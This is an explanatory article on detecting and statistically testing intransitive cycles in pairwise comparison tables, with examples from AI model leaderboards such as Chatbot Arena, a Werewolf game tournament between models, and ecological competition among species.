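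If every pair has a winner, checking triads is also enough to detect longer cycles. Suppose P beats Q, Q beats R, R beats S and S beats P. If R beats P, then P, Q and R form a circular triad. If P beats R, then P, R and S form one. *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals* gives this argument for four options, and it extends to cycles of any length. A complete table is therefore transitive exactly when it has no circular triads, as *Transitivity in Inhomogeneous Random Tournaments* (Chatterjee and Bhattacharya, 2026) notes.

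### Turning the count into an index

Three triads are a lot among five models and very few among fifty. Kendall and Babington Smith's coefficient of consistency, $\zeta$, adjusts for this by dividing the count $d$ by the largest count possible:

$$\zeta = 1-\frac{d}{d_{\max}},\qquad d_{\max}=\begin{cases}(n^3-n)/24 & n \text{ odd}\\ (n^3-4n)/24 & n \text{ even}\end{cases}$$

It equals 1 when there are no cycles and 0 when there are as many as possible. For the invented table, it is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4.

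Researchers who study dominance in animals often use Landau's linearity index instead. It measures how widely the numbers of wins spread around their average:

$$h=\frac{12}{n^3-n}\sum_i\left(a_i-\frac{n-1}{2}\right)^2$$

In the invented table the average is 2 wins, the squared deviations add up to 4, and $h$ is 12/120 × 4 = 0.4 again. Ecologists who study competing species have a third index, relative intransitivity, which Guo and Zhang (2026), in *A Mechanism of Food‐Web Complexity Emergence Under Multiple Environmental Drivers*, give as

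$$RI=1-\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{\mathrm{obs}}-\mathrm{Var}_{\min}}{\mathrm{Var}_{\max}-\mathrm{Var}_{\min}}$$

Here $\mathrm{Var}_{\mathrm{obs}}$ is the variance of the competitors' win counts, and the other two are the smallest and largest variances possible for that number of competitors. In the example, the variance is 0.8, the minimum is 0 and the maximum is 2, so $RI$ is 0.6.

These indices all rescale the same triad count. The wins in a complete table always add up to $n(n-1)/2$, so the sum of their squares, and with it the triad count, depends only on their variance. As the variance falls from its maximum to its minimum, the count rises linearly from 0 to $d_{\max}$. $RI$ is therefore $d/d_{\max}$, which equals $1-\zeta$. Landau's index $h$ equals $\zeta$ when $n$ is odd. When $n$ is even, the models can't all have the same number of wins, so $h$ never reaches 0 (its minimum for four models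 is 0.2). It is then slightly higher than $\zeta$ whenever there are cycles.

The calculations above assume that each pair contributes a 1 or a 0. It is easy to enter win rates into the variance formula by mistake, and $RI$ then no longer measures cycles. The win rates in the invented table give an $RI$ of 0.89. If A beat E 88% of the time, as the other nine results predict, there would be no cycle, but the win rates would still give 0.73 because the matches are fairly close.

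Even used correctly, the coefficient is hard to compare across tables of different sizes. Pokharel and colleagues rewrite it in terms of $r$, the share of triples that are cyclic:

$$\zeta = 1-4r\,\frac{n-2}{n+1}\quad(n \text{ odd}),\qquad \zeta = 1-4r\,\frac{n-1}{n+2}\quad(n \text{ even})$$

If 10% of triples are cyclic, $\zeta$ is 0.80 for five models and 0.62 for 57. It is safer to report $r$ as well.

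In *Ranking Unraveled*, Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues (2024) counted circular triads in two sets of human votes on language models. A Chatbot Arena data set with 57 models and 244,978 comparisons had 393 triads. A data set from SLAM, a tool for comparing models on domain-specific tasks, had 19 triads among 11 models and 2,858 comparisons. The triads make up 1.3% of all possible triples for Arena and 11.5% for SLAM, and the coefficients of consistency are 0.95 and 0.65. Arena is therefore much more consistent, even though it has about twenty times as many cycles. Part of the difference may be noise, since SLAM had about 52 comparisons per pair and Arena averaged about 150, though very unevenly spread.

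### Listing the triads and the results they share

The win counts give the number of triads but not their members. We can list the members by checking each result in turn. For E's win over A, each model that loses to A and beats E completes a triad. B, C and D all qualify, so that win is part of three triads.

A large table can be written as a matrix $M$, with a 1 in row $i$, column $j$ if model $i$ beats model $j$, and a 0 otherwise. To count the cyclic triads, Daynauth and colleagues cube this matrix, add up the diagonal and divide by 3, because the diagonal counts each triad once from each of its members. If model $i$ beats model $j$, the entry in row $j$, column $i$ of $M^2$ is the number of cyclic triads that contain that result.

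The last column below gives the change in the total count if that one result went the other way.

| Result | Triads containing it | Change if reversed |
|---|---|---|
| E beats A | 3 | −3 |
| A beats B | 1 | −1 |
| D beats E | 1 | −1 |
| A beats C | 1 | 0 |
| C beats E | 1 | 0 |
| A beats D | 1 | +1 |
| B beats E | 1 | +1 |
| B beats C | 0 | 0 |
| C beats D | 0 | 0 |
| B beats D | 0 | +1 |

Reversing a result breaks the cyclic triads that contain it but can create others. The net number removed is the loser's wins minus the winner's wins plus one. For E's win over A, this is 3 − 1 + 1 = 3. The result whose reversal removes the most triads is therefore an upset, a win by a model with few wins over a model with many.

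In an otherwise perfect order, an upset creates one circular triad for every model ranked between the two involved. An upset between neighbours creates none and only swaps their places. If 20 models each beat every model below them, except that the last beats the first, the table has 18 circular triads out of a possible 330. Both $\zeta$ and Landau's index are still 0.95. *socialh*, a paper on software for analysing animal hierarchies, gives 0.9 as the usual threshold for a strongly linear hierarchy, so this table passes even though its top model loses to its bottom one. With only five models, the same upset lowers $\zeta$ to 0.4.

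### The fewest results to reverse

Slater's index avoids this by counting upsets directly. It is the smallest number of results one would have to reverse to remove every cycle. Mass et al. (1995) call the orders that contradict only that many results "nearest adjoining orders". For the invented table the index is 1, and the only such order is A, B, C, D, E, which contradicts only E's win over A. The Bradley-Terry ranking in the first section placed E above D, so it contradicts two results.

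There can be several nearest adjoining orders. A single cycle of three models has three, each starting with a different model, and the index provides no basis for choosing among them.

Slater's index can also differ between tables with the same triad count. Suppose we reverse the cycle among A, C and E, so that A beats E, E beats C and C beats A, and change nothing else. Each of the three gains one win and loses one, so the win totals stay the same, and with them the triad count, $\zeta$, $h$ and $RI$. But the cyclic triads are now A-B-C, A-E-C and C-D-E. The first and last share only one model, so they have no result in common, and removing all the cycles takes two reversals. The original table takes only one, because it has a single odd result.

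The drawback is that trying every order becomes impractical beyond a dozen or so models. *Determining a Slater Winner is Complete for Parallel Access to NP* (2021) proves that even deciding whether a given competitor can come first in a nearest adjoining order is at least as hard as the NP-complete problems, for which nobody knows a fast general method. Tables of leaderboard size are still usually manageable. *Finding a dominance order most consistent with a linear hierarchy* describes a swapping procedure for animal groups that handles up to 80 individuals. It minimises the number of contradicted results, then breaks ties between orders by minimising the total strength of those results. Mikhailov and Siraj use a shortcut close to the table above. They reverse the results most responsible for three-way cycles, trying to keep the number of reversals small, and got outcomes similar to those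 of an optimisation method.

A ranking with fewer contradictions isn't necessarily more accurate. Gupta and Kumar ranked their eight summarising systems by exact fewest reversals and by plain win rate, then compared both rankings with human ratings of coherence. For two of the four AI judges, both rankings agreed with the human ratings equally well. Fewest reversals put one more of the 28 pairs of systems in the human order for a third judge, and one fewer for the fourth. They explain that there were few cycles to repair. For Mistral-Small-3.1, the judge with the most cycles, agreement with humans was close to zero under every method, so removing cycles couldn't fix its main problem.

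### Tables with missing pairs

The win-count formula needs a winner for every pair. An old remedy is to give each model half a win when the two were never compared. De Vries (1995), in *An improved test of linearity in dominance hierarchies*, showed that this makes the linearity index systematically too low. If the A–E comparison is missing from the invented table, half-wins give $h$ = 0.65. A win for A would give 1 and a win for E would give 0.4, so the half-win result is below their average of 0.7.

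Shizuka and McDonald (2012), in *A social network perspective on measurements of dominance hierarchies*, proposed triangle transitivity, which does not fill in missing comparisons. It is the share of transitive triples among those in which all three pairs have been compared. If coin flips decided every comparison, the score would average 75%. The full invented table scores 70%. Without the A–E comparison, only seven triples are complete, and all of them are transitive, so the score rises to 100%.

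A triple with one missing result can still show whether a cycle is possible. Shizuka and McDonald (2015), in *The network motif architecture of dominance hierarchies*, sort such triples into three kinds. If one competitor beat both of the others, or lost to both, the missing result can't produce a cycle. Only a "pass-along" triple, in which P beats Q, Q beats R, and P and R never met, can turn out cyclic. An analyst can therefore count how many pass-along triples each missing comparison would complete. Without A–E, the invented table has three, through B, C and D. It therefore has either 0 or 3 circular triads, and running the A–E comparison would show which.

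Ties leave similar gaps. Daynauth and colleagues also report the percentage of transitive triples that each ranking method kept in order, and their SLAM percentages are consistent only with a total of 120 such triples. Adding the 19 cyclic triples gives 139 of the 165 possible, so the other 26 probably contained a tied or missing pair. Cycles would then make up 13.7% of the complete triples, instead of 11.5% of all possible triples.

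Some authors also count triples with ties as inconsistent, which gives much larger numbers. If P beats Q, R beats S and the other four pairs tie, there is no cycle of wins. All four triples are still inconsistent by the rule in *Inconsistency in the ordinal pairwise comparisons method with and without ties* (2017), because two models that both tie with a third should be equal. Without ties, four models can have at most two inconsistent triples.

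Contests between attackers and defending models have no triads, so the analyst has to count cycles of four. In each cycle, one attacker beats the first defender and loses to the second, while the other attacker does the reverse.

### Margins, sample sizes and the top of the ranking

Reducing each pair to a winner discards the margin. E would create the same three triads whether it beat A 99% of the time or 51%. If E won 101 of its 200 comparisons with A, $\zeta$ would be 0.4, and if it won 99, $\zeta$ would be 1. Near the top of a leaderboard, where many pairs are almost even, a few votes can change the count a lot. Results that no scores can reproduce may also contain no triad, like Xing's three items in the first section.

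Counting cycles this way also discards the number of votes, so a majority of 3 to 2 has the same effect as one of 3,000 to 2,000. Shizuka and McDonald (2015) consider such measures unreliable on very little data, so they left out data sets with fewer than two interactions per individual and groups of five or fewer animals. That size limit would also have excluded the five-model example.

The number of triads also doesn't determine the number of longer cycles. Besides its triads, the invented table has three cycles of four models and one of all five. Yu and colleagues measured the share of competitors that are in at least one cycle. That share is 100% in the invented table, and reversing E's win over A would reduce it to zero.

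Someone choosing a model mostly needs to know whether the cycles include the top models. Among 20 models, a single circular triad gives $\zeta$ = 0.997 whether it involves the top three, which leaves no clear winner, or the bottom three, in which case the leader still beats everyone. You can tell these cases apart by sorting the models by wins and checking whether the first $k$ beat every model below them. They do if their wins total $k(k-1)/2+k(n-k)$, the maximum possible for $k$ models, and then no cycle includes models from both groups. In the invented table, the running totals for $k$ = 1 to 4 are 3, 6, 8 and 9, and the required totals are 4, 7, 9 and 10. Each is one short because E, sorted last, beat A, sorted first.

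## Testing whether the cycles could be noise

Three equally strong models will rarely look equal in a finite set of votes, and a quarter of the time their majorities will form a cycle. Counting triads can't separate these accidents from real cycles. A statistical test compares the results with a null model, which describes what the data would look like without real cycles. The test's p-value is the chance that the null model would produce results at least as extreme as the observed ones.

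### What each rejection shows

People who test for cycles use several null models, and rejecting one may give no evidence about the others. The last column shows each one applied to the invented table from the first section, which has 200 comparisons per pair.

| Null model | What rejecting it shows | Invented table |
|---|---|---|
| A coin flip decides who wins each pair | The results contain some order | Not rejected: 3 circular triads, against 2.5 by chance |
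| Bradley-Terry | One score per model does not fit | Rejected: misfit of 158, where noise averages about 6 |
| Weak stochastic transitivity | At least one cycle is real | p of about 0.005, before correcting for the number of pairs |

The coin-flip model is the oldest and the least useful here. Five models can produce 1,024 different patterns of wins, of which 120 contain no cycle, so even a perfect order among five models has a p-value of 0.12. With six models it falls to 0.02. On a large leaderboard, almost any set of results passes the test. Coin flips would give the 57 Arena models in the previous section about 7,300 circular triads, and they had 393. The gap shows that the models differ in strength, which was already known, since GPT-4 was clearly better than the weakest models on the list. It doesn't show whether the 393 triads were real.

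A related test shuffles results between models to check whether the models differ at all. *PerfArena* (2026) applied it to 13 language models, ranked by the performance of the code they write. On its larger set of problems, the models clearly differed in speed and energy use (p below 0.001), but not in peak memory (p = 0.09). A ranking by peak memory, and any cycles in it, would therefore have been mostly noise.

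### The likelihood-ratio test of Bradley-Terry

The likelihood-ratio test measures how much better the observed win rates fit the votes than the best Bradley-Terry scores do. If the first model of a pair won $w$ of $n$ comparisons and the fitted scores give it a win probability of $\hat p$, the statistic is

$$G=2\sum_{\text{pairs}}\left[w\ln\frac{w}{n\hat p}+(n-w)\ln\frac{n-w}{n(1-\hat p)}\right]$$

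The procedure is short.

1. Fit the Bradley-Terry model and compute $\hat p$ for every compared pair.
2. Compute $G$, counting a term as zero if its number of wins is zero.
3. Compare $G$ with a chi-squared distribution. Its degrees of freedom are the number of compared pairs minus the number of models plus one, provided that comparisons link all the models together.

This is the number of independent loops from the first section, which is 6 for the invented table. If only noise were present, $G$ would average about 6 and exceed 12.6 only 5% of the time. The actual value is 158, of which the pairing of A with E contributes 93. Most of the rest comes from other pairs that include A or E, because the fit lowers A's score and raises E's to account for E's wins over A, which makes it fit their other results badly.

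An analyst can have good evidence against Bradley-Terry and almost none for a cycle. Suppose each pair had met only 20 times, with the same win rates. $G$ would be about 16, and the test would still reject Bradley-Terry (p ≈ 0.015). But E would lead A by only 12 wins to 8, and two equal models would produce a lead at least that large, in one direction or the other, half the time. If A and E were equal, there would be no majority cycle, but one score per model would still fit badly, because the other nine results imply that A should beat E 88% of the time.

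### The parametric bootstrap

The chi-squared distribution is an approximation, and it can be poor when many pairs have few votes. The parametric bootstrap replaces it with simulation.

1. Fit the Bradley-Terry model to the real votes.
2. For each pair, simulate as many votes as it really received, using the fitted win probability.
3. Refit the model to the simulated votes and compute the same measure of misfit as for the real ones.
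4. Repeat a few thousand times. The p-value is the share of simulated tables with at least as much misfit as the real table.

Step 3 works with any measure, including $G$, the number of circular triads, and the cyclic share. The cyclic share is the fraction of the squared log-odds that no set of scores can reproduce, and the section on measuring misfit shows how to compute it. The simulation has to use the same sample sizes and missing pairs as the real data, because both affect how much misfit noise creates. If the analyst counts ties as half-wins, the simulation should include ties too. A tie moves a win rate less than a win or a loss does, so simulating only wins and losses would overstate the noise.

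Both procedures assume that votes are independent, which is often false when the same prompts or voters contribute many comparisons. The tests then underestimate noise. In *PerfArena*, 53 of the 78 pairs of models differed significantly in speed when the bootstrap resampled the smallest units of the data, but only 42 did when it resampled whole programming problems, keeping all the results on a problem together. On a smaller set of problems, the number fell from 33 to 21. The equivalent for a leaderboard is to resample prompts or voters instead of single votes.

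### How small a misfit a test can find

Makur and Singh (2024), in *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model*, worked out the smallest misfit that any test can reliably detect. They measure misfit roughly as the typical gap between the true win rates and those of the nearest Bradley-Terry model. For $n$ models with $k$ comparisons per pair, and no pairs missing, the threshold shrinks in proportion to

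$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{nk}}$$

Quadrupling the votes per pair halves the smallest misfit an overall test can detect, and so does quadrupling the number of models. The test adds up small departures across the whole table, so it can become very sensitive even if no pair gets many votes. Determining which model wins a particular pair still depends on the votes for that pair. On a big leaderboard, we should therefore expect to detect misfit well before we can identify any specific cycle.

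Makur and Singh's test uses a random walk in which a walker moves from one model to others in proportion to how often they beat it. In the long run, the walker goes from X to Y exactly as often as from Y to X for every pair of models if and only if Bradley-Terry holds. The test adds up the squared differences between these frequencies and corrects for noise, which requires at least two comparisons per pair. In their experiments, Makur and Singh set the cutoff with a permutation method.

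*Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models* (Makur and Singh, 2025) extends the theory to models that use a different curve to turn score differences into win probabilities. This matters because Bradley-Terry could fail just because its curve is wrong, even if there are no cycles or matchup effects. The threshold shrinks at the same rate. The paper also gives error bounds that hold no matter when the analyst stops collecting data. With an ordinary test, someone who checks a leaderboard every day and stops at the first p-value below 0.05 will find false cycles far more than 5% of the time.

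Large tables with many missing pairs remain difficult to test. *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (2026) describes a method that estimates scores twice, once from all the comparisons and once without the suspected cyclic part, and checks whether the two sets agree. The analyst must already know which competitors might be involved in cycles. According to the paper, finding those competitors may be as hard as detecting the misfit.

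### Misfit reported as intransitivity

Some papers use "intransitivity" for any departure from Bradley-Terry. Spearing, Tawn and colleagues (2023), in *Modelling intransitivity in pairwise comparisons with application to baseball data*, define it for each pair of teams as the difference between the true log-odds and the log-odds implied by the teams' Bradley-Terry scores. Their model lets each pair have an adjustment, which takes one of a small number of values. It predicted held-out American League games better than Bradley-Terry in all nine seasons they studied. That is decent evidence that some teams do better against particular opponents than their overall strength suggests, but it doesn't show that any three teams beat each other in a circle.

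*Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity* (Lee and Chen, 2025) reports that more than 70% of triples violate transitivity in its best-predicting model of professional matches in the video game StarCraft II. The paper counts a triple as a violation when a player does at least as well against the stronger of two opponents as against the weaker one. Such a triple fails strong stochastic transitivity, but it may still have a clear order. Most of these triples can't be cycles, because at most about a quarter of all triples in a large table can be circular, whatever the results.

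### The test on Arena votes

The most direct evidence about an AI leaderboard is a test that Xing published in July 2026, using 57,477 Arena votes on 64 models. Xing dropped ties and pairs with few votes, then kept the largest group of models linked by the remaining comparisons. This left 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 decisive votes, about 200 per pair. These pairs form 74 − 32 + 1 = 43 independent loops.

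The cyclic share was 4.2%. To find out how much of that noise could explain, Xing ran a parametric bootstrap with 2,000 simulated tables. The simulated tables had an average cyclic share of 2.5%, and 95% of them were below 3.5%. Only 0.8% reached the real value, so p = 0.008. The likelihood-ratio test agreed, with $G$ = 70.6 on 43 degrees of freedom and a bootstrap p-value of 0.007. (The chi-squared approximation gives about 0.005.)

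Xing then varied the choices that went into the test.

| Version of the test | Result |
|---|---|
| At least 100 decisive votes per pair | p = 0.008 |
| At least 50 | p = 0.046 |
| At least 200 | p = 0.008 |
| Ties counted as half-wins, same pairs | p = 0.06 |
| Ties counted as half-wins, sparser pairs added | Not significant |
| Coding prompts only | Cyclic share 8.1% against 4.5% from noise, p = 0.088 |
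| Creative prompts only | Cyclic share 4.1% against 2.9% from noise |
| Mathematical prompts only | No excess |

The misfit remains when the vote threshold changes but weakens when ties are added back. Xing plausibly attributes this to dilution, since many ties carry no information about which answer is better. But nearly a third of all votes were ties, so a result that depends on leaving them out is less secure than p = 0.008 suggests. The split by prompt type left too few comparisons for a proper test, but Xing calls the pattern suggestive because coding answers are the hardest to evaluate and show the largest excess, as expected if limited attention were the cause.

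Xing cautions that the votes pool many prompts and many voters, which can itself create cyclic structure. A significant excess within one type of prompt would have counted against that explanation, but the coding result falls just short of significance. Xing also notes that the test covers only the pairs that Arena chose to sample often enough, which may not be typical.

The misfit is also small. After allowing for noise, Xing estimates that the best set of scores loses 0.0013 bits per comparison, where a fair coin flip carries one bit. Because the null model is Bradley-Terry, the test does not identify a group of models that beat each other in a circle. With about 200 votes per pair, such a cycle would be very hard to detect among closely matched models.

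### Testing for the cycle itself

Evidence for a cycle requires a null model that allows every kind of misfit except cycles. Weak stochastic transitivity does this, since it requires only that the majorities be consistent with some order. In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky reported that some people's choices between gambles seemed cyclic. Because people don't always choose the same way twice, others had to ask whether the cycles were due to chance. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (Toyoda, 2026) briefly traces the work that followed. Iverson and Falmagne developed a likelihood-ratio test in 1985. Later studies of honey bees and gray jays tested individual pairs, sometimes with a correction for the number of tests.

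A test of this kind is called order-constrained. It looks for the win rates that fit the votes best among all those without a cycle, then measures how much worse they fit than the observed rates. In the invented table, the cheapest way to remove every cycle is to move A against E to exactly 50% and leave the other nine results alone. The cost is

$$2\times200\times\left(0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.5}+0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.5}\right)\approx 8.05$$

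The usual chi-squared p-value doesn't apply to this statistic. If A and E were truly even, about half of all samples would show A ahead and contain no cycle, so their statistic would be zero. The correct reference distribution is therefore a mixture that includes a point mass at zero. In simple cases like this one, the test just checks whether the weakest win in the cycle could be luck.

Even a real majority cycle can come from voters who are individually consistent, as in Condorcet's paradox. Michel Regenwetter and colleagues argued in 2010 that psychologists should therefore test a different null model, in which each choice comes from some consistent ranking but the ranking may vary from one choice to the next. At most two of the three statements "A is better than B", "B is better than E" and "E is better than A" can be true in a consistent ranking, so the three win rates can't add up to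 more than 200%, however the rankings vary.

In the invented table, the three percentages add up to 69 + 77 + 60 = 206%. A mixture of consistent rankings can't produce a true sum above 200%, but this sum has a standard error of nearly 6 percentage points, so the excess of 6 could easily be chance. A real cycle is likely given the number of votes, but there are too few votes to rule out that it comes from a mixture of voters with different tastes.

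### Evidence that there is no cycle

Failing to reject transitivity doesn't show that the results are transitive, because there may be too little data to detect a violation. Toyoda reverses the hypotheses, making the failure of weak stochastic transitivity the null hypothesis, so rejecting it is evidence for a consistent order.

For each triple, the test computes how far the results would have to move, in the same likelihood-ratio units as above, before the triple violated transitivity in either direction. The statistic $T$ is the smallest of these distances over all triples. The analyst can conclude that there are no cycles at the 5% level if $T$ exceeds 4.23, and at the 1% level if it exceeds 7.29. These cutoffs don't depend on the number of models, because the test rules out cycles only when every triple passes.

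The invented table gives $T$ = 0 because A, B and E already form a cycle. If A had beaten E 88% of the time, as the other results predict, $T$ would be about 16, which would be strong evidence of a consistent order. The triples closest to forming a cycle would then be B-C-D and C-D-E, and in each triple two wins of 60% would have to drop to 50%.

In Toyoda's simulations with 3, 10 and 15 models, the test falsely claimed transitivity about 5% of the time in the worst case, as intended. An earlier method exceeded 5% when some pairs were exactly even, a situation its theory excludes, but it was generally better at confirming an order when every win rate was 55%. Toyoda's test requires every pair to be compared the same number of times. A game tournament can meet that condition, but Arena's votes don't.

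### Confirming one named cycle

An analyst can confirm a particular cycle by testing whether each of its win rates is above 50%. Every win has to pass, because the cycle exists only if all of them are real. If the analyst named the cycle before looking at the data, the three tests for a three-way cycle can each use the 5% level without correction. A false cycle contains at least one win that isn't real, and that win would pass its own test at most 5% of the time.

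In the cycle of A, B and E, A won 138 of 200 comparisons with B, and B won 154 of 200 with E. Both results are very unlikely to be noise. The weakest link is E's 120 wins in 200 against A. Its p-value is 0.0047 by the normal approximation and 0.0057 by the exact binomial test, so the cycle passes.

If the analyst found the cycle by searching the table, the p-value needs correcting, because each of the ten pairs was a chance for a lucky majority to close a loop. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies each p-value by the number of pairs. The result is just below 0.05 with the first p-value and just above it with the second. Holm's correction, which *PerfArena* used, misses fewer real differences and protects equally well against false positives. It multiplies the smallest p-value by ten, the next by nine and so on, never letting a corrected value fall below the one before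 it. Six of the ten results in the invented table are so lopsided that they pass easily. The other four, including E's win over A, are all 120 to 80, and the multiplier has dropped to four when the test reaches them. Their corrected p-value is about 0.02, so the cycle is still statistically significant.

The correction grows quickly with the number of models. A leaderboard of 32 models has 496 pairs, and even E's 120 wins in 200 would be unconvincing after a search through all of them. Splitting the prompts in half, as in the second section, avoids most of this correction, because tests on the second half need correcting only for the few cycles found in the first.

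If a cycle passes the test, more votes of the same kind would reproduce it, but the judge or the mix of prompts could still be causing it.

### How many comparisons a test needs

The power of a test is its chance of detecting a difference that really exists, and analysts often aim for 80%. For a single pair with a true win rate of $p$, tested in both directions at the 5% level, the number of decisive comparisons needed is approximately

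$$n=\frac{\left(1.96\times 0.5+0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}\right)^2}{(p-0.5)^2}$$

The last column uses the Bonferroni correction for ten pairs, which replaces 1.96 with 2.81.

| True win rate | One pair | One pair out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 47 | 80 |
| 60% | 194 | 330 |
| 55% | 783 | 1,330 |
| 52% | 4,900 | 8,300 |
| 51% | 19,600 | 33,300 |

Halving the margin over 50% roughly quadruples the number of comparisons needed. The 200 comparisons per pair in the invented table are about enough to detect its 60% win rates, but 12 wins in 20 could easily be chance (p = 0.5). The scores of the top ten models on the Arena leaderboard imply win rates of at most 52% between them, and detecting a 52% win rate would take about 4,900 decisive votes per pair.

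These figures are for one link. If all three links of a cycle have a true win rate of 60% and each gets 194 comparisons, the chance that all three pass is only about 51%. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 290 comparisons per link, or about 7,300 if the true win rates are 52%.

### Cycles read from raw percentages

Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair (2026) used a less careful test in *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback*. They checked seven tables of human preferences to see which assumptions a cheap method of finding the best model could safely make. They compared the raw percentages with 50%, found violations of weak stochastic transitivity in four of the seven tables, and concluded that such violations are "quite common in real-world preference data".

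One example comes from Arena votes on image generators, which the paper labels A to H. B beat D 52% of the time, D beat C 52% of the time, and C beat B 51% of the time. The paper doesn't test these margins. By the table above, confirming them would take about 4,900 votes for each 52% result and 19,600 for the 51% result.

A cycle there would also be likely from luck alone. The four models B, C, D and E were all within two percentage points of even against each other. If they were exactly equal, their majorities would contain at least one cycle 62.5% of the time. In another example from Arena, Gemini 2.0 Flash beats Gemini 1.5 Pro, which beats Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which beats Gemini 2.0 Flash. This cycle was also reported without a test of whether it could be noise. For three further data sets, Gharat and colleagues included models as long as each pair had at least one comparison. A pair with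 a single comparison has a win rate of 0% or 100%, regardless of the models' relative strength.

None of this weakens the paper's method much, because the method doesn't require cycles to exist. It assumes only that some model beats all the others. For the image generators, larger margins support that assumption, with A winning at least 60% of the time against every rival. But the paper's examples are weak evidence that cycles are common.

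### Cycles that vanished in Werewolf

Game Arena's Werewolf tournament shows what happens to such cycles as the data grow. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 31,472 games between eight models. In each game, two players are secretly werewolves and try to eliminate the other six, who try to identify them and vote them out. The paper counted one model as beating another whenever it scored higher in a game, which in practice means its team won and the other's lost.

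In the full data, the majorities contained no cycle. Gemini 3 Pro Preview came first, GPT-5 mini came last, and three different ranking methods produced the same order. To test how stable this result was, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues drew 1,000 random samples of 31,472 games each, with replacement, and counted the cycles. The average was 0.047 cycles per sample, so at most 47 of the 1,000 samples contained a cycle. When they drew only 1,000 games per sample, the average rose to 2.048.

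Resampling whole games was the right choice here, because one game can decide as many as twelve pairings (two werewolves against six opponents), and treating those as independent results would have made the order look more certain than it was. The few cycles in the full-size samples probably involved models with nearly equal ratings, such as Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.2, which were two Elo points apart.

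The result covers a model's average performance over all roles and teammates. One model might still have a tactic that works against another in particular roles, and pooling would hide it. Small samples of the pooled results were misleading, because stopping after 1,000 games would have shown about two cycles on average, while the full data contain none.

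## What ecologists found when they looked for cycles among species

Ecologists have looked for cycles since the 1970s because cycles might explain why so many similar species live side by side. A plant that outcompetes all the others for light, water and space should eventually take over the meadow, yet most meadows contain many species. The usual explanation is that species have different niches, using different resources or the same ones at different times, so each species limits its own numbers more than its neighbours'. Cycles offer another explanation, in which no species can take over permanently because each one that spreads makes room for the species that beats it.

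Estimates of how common such cycles are range from almost none to more than 65% of the sites studied. Much of this gap seems to come from how ecologists obtained their comparison tables.

### Three strains of *E. coli*

The best-known experiment used three strains of the gut bacterium *E. coli*. One makes a toxin, one is sensitive to it and one resists it. The toxin-maker kills the sensitive strain, the sensitive strain outgrows the resistant one, and the resistant strain outgrows the toxin-maker. Kerr and colleagues (2002) found that all three survived when the bacteria competed only with their neighbours on a plate, but that diversity quickly collapsed when they competed over longer distances.

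In *Survival of the weakest in non-transitive asymmetric interactions* (2020), Liao, Miano and colleagues point out that this experiment lasted only seven days and didn't measure how strongly each strain beat the next. They engineered a new cycle from three strains, Red, Green and Blue, each with its own toxin. When only two strains shared a plate, Red eliminated Green before day 5, Green eliminated Blue by day 6, and Blue eliminated Red by day 7. When all three started together at random positions, Blue took over at four of the five starting densities. At the other density, all three lasted the full 30 days.

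Blue won because it had the weakest toxin. It killed Red so slowly that Red had time to eliminate Green, the only strain that could kill Blue. Blue then wiped out Red. To check this explanation, Liao and colleagues reversed the direction of the cycle while keeping the toxins the same, and Blue won again. In their simulations with other toxin strengths, either all three strains coexisted or Green won, and the outcome also depended on where each strain started.

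So a cycle can be real, with a decisive winner in every pair, and still not preserve diversity. *The effects of intransitive competition on coexistence* (2017) found the same in simulations, where loops could stabilise or destabilise a community depending on their length and how they were connected. Finding a cycle in AI rankings likewise doesn't by itself show that it matters to anyone choosing a model.

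### Three ways to obtain the table

With three strains it is easy to test every pair. With 18 species there are 153 pairs, so ecologists often use less direct methods.

| Method | What ecologists record | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Direct contests | How two species do when grown together | Many experiments, and the rest of the community is absent |
| Observed overgrowth or replacement | Which species takes another's place in nature | Some pairs rarely meet, and other species may affect the result |
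| Inference from abundances | How common each species is at many sites or times | Nobody observes a contest |

Overgrowth is easy to see in bryozoans, small aquatic animals that live in colonies fixed to one spot. When two colonies grow into each other, one may cover the other, or the contest may end in a draw. *Competitive hierarchies in bryozoan assemblages mitigate network instability* (Koch, Neutel and colleagues, 2023) counted these outcomes in 30 Arctic and Antarctic assemblages of 5 to 11 species. In every assemblage, the species formed a perfect or almost perfect hierarchy.

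### Inferring contests from abundances

*Matrix models for quantifying competitive intransitivity from species abundance data* (Ulrich, Soliveres and colleagues, 2014) describes a way to estimate the table without observing any contests. The method treats the landscape as many identical patches, each occupied by one species, with seeds of every species reaching every patch.

1. Guess a competition table, in which $c_{ij}$ is the probability that species $i$ beats species $j$.
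2. Convert it into a replacement table, in which $p_{ij}$ is the probability that $i$ takes over a patch held by $j$ in one time step. The challengers arrive in random order, and the first to beat the occupant gets the patch. With three species $i$, $j$ and $k$,

$$p_{ij}=\tfrac12 c_{ij}+\tfrac12 c_{jk}c_{ij}$$

because $i$ either arrives first and wins, or arrives after $j$ has already fought off $k$.

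3. Apply the replacement table repeatedly until each species' share of the patches settles down.
4. Compare these shares with the real abundances. Repeat the process for 100,000 random competition tables, keep those that fit best, and measure how cyclic they are.

The difficulty is that very different tables can produce the same abundances. The first column of figures below is an example from Ulrich and colleagues, and the second is an invented table that produces the same abundances.

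| | With a cycle | Without a cycle |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 80% | 55% |
| B beats C | 80% | 49% |
| A beats C | 30% | 55% |
| Final shares of A, B and C | 37%, 31%, 32% | 37%, 31%, 32% |

Three species have three unknown win rates but only two independent shares, since the shares must add up to 100%. Ten species have 45 unknown win rates but only nine independent shares. If every site is an estimate of the same equilibrium, sampling more sites only measures those nine numbers more precisely. Ulrich and colleagues acknowledge that there is no unique solution. Repeated samples over time contain more information, but *Emergent coexistence and the limits of reductionism in ecological communities* notes that several sets of interactions can often fit the same time series, even when the underlying model is correct.

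It also matters which table the analyst checks for cycles. Suppose A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 55% of the time, and A beats C 95% of the time. The contests form a clear hierarchy, but the formula above gives a cycle of replacements:

- B takes 44% of A's patches in each step, and A takes 43% of B's.
- C takes 33% of B's patches, and B takes 29% of C's.
- A takes 69% of C's patches, and C takes 4% of A's.

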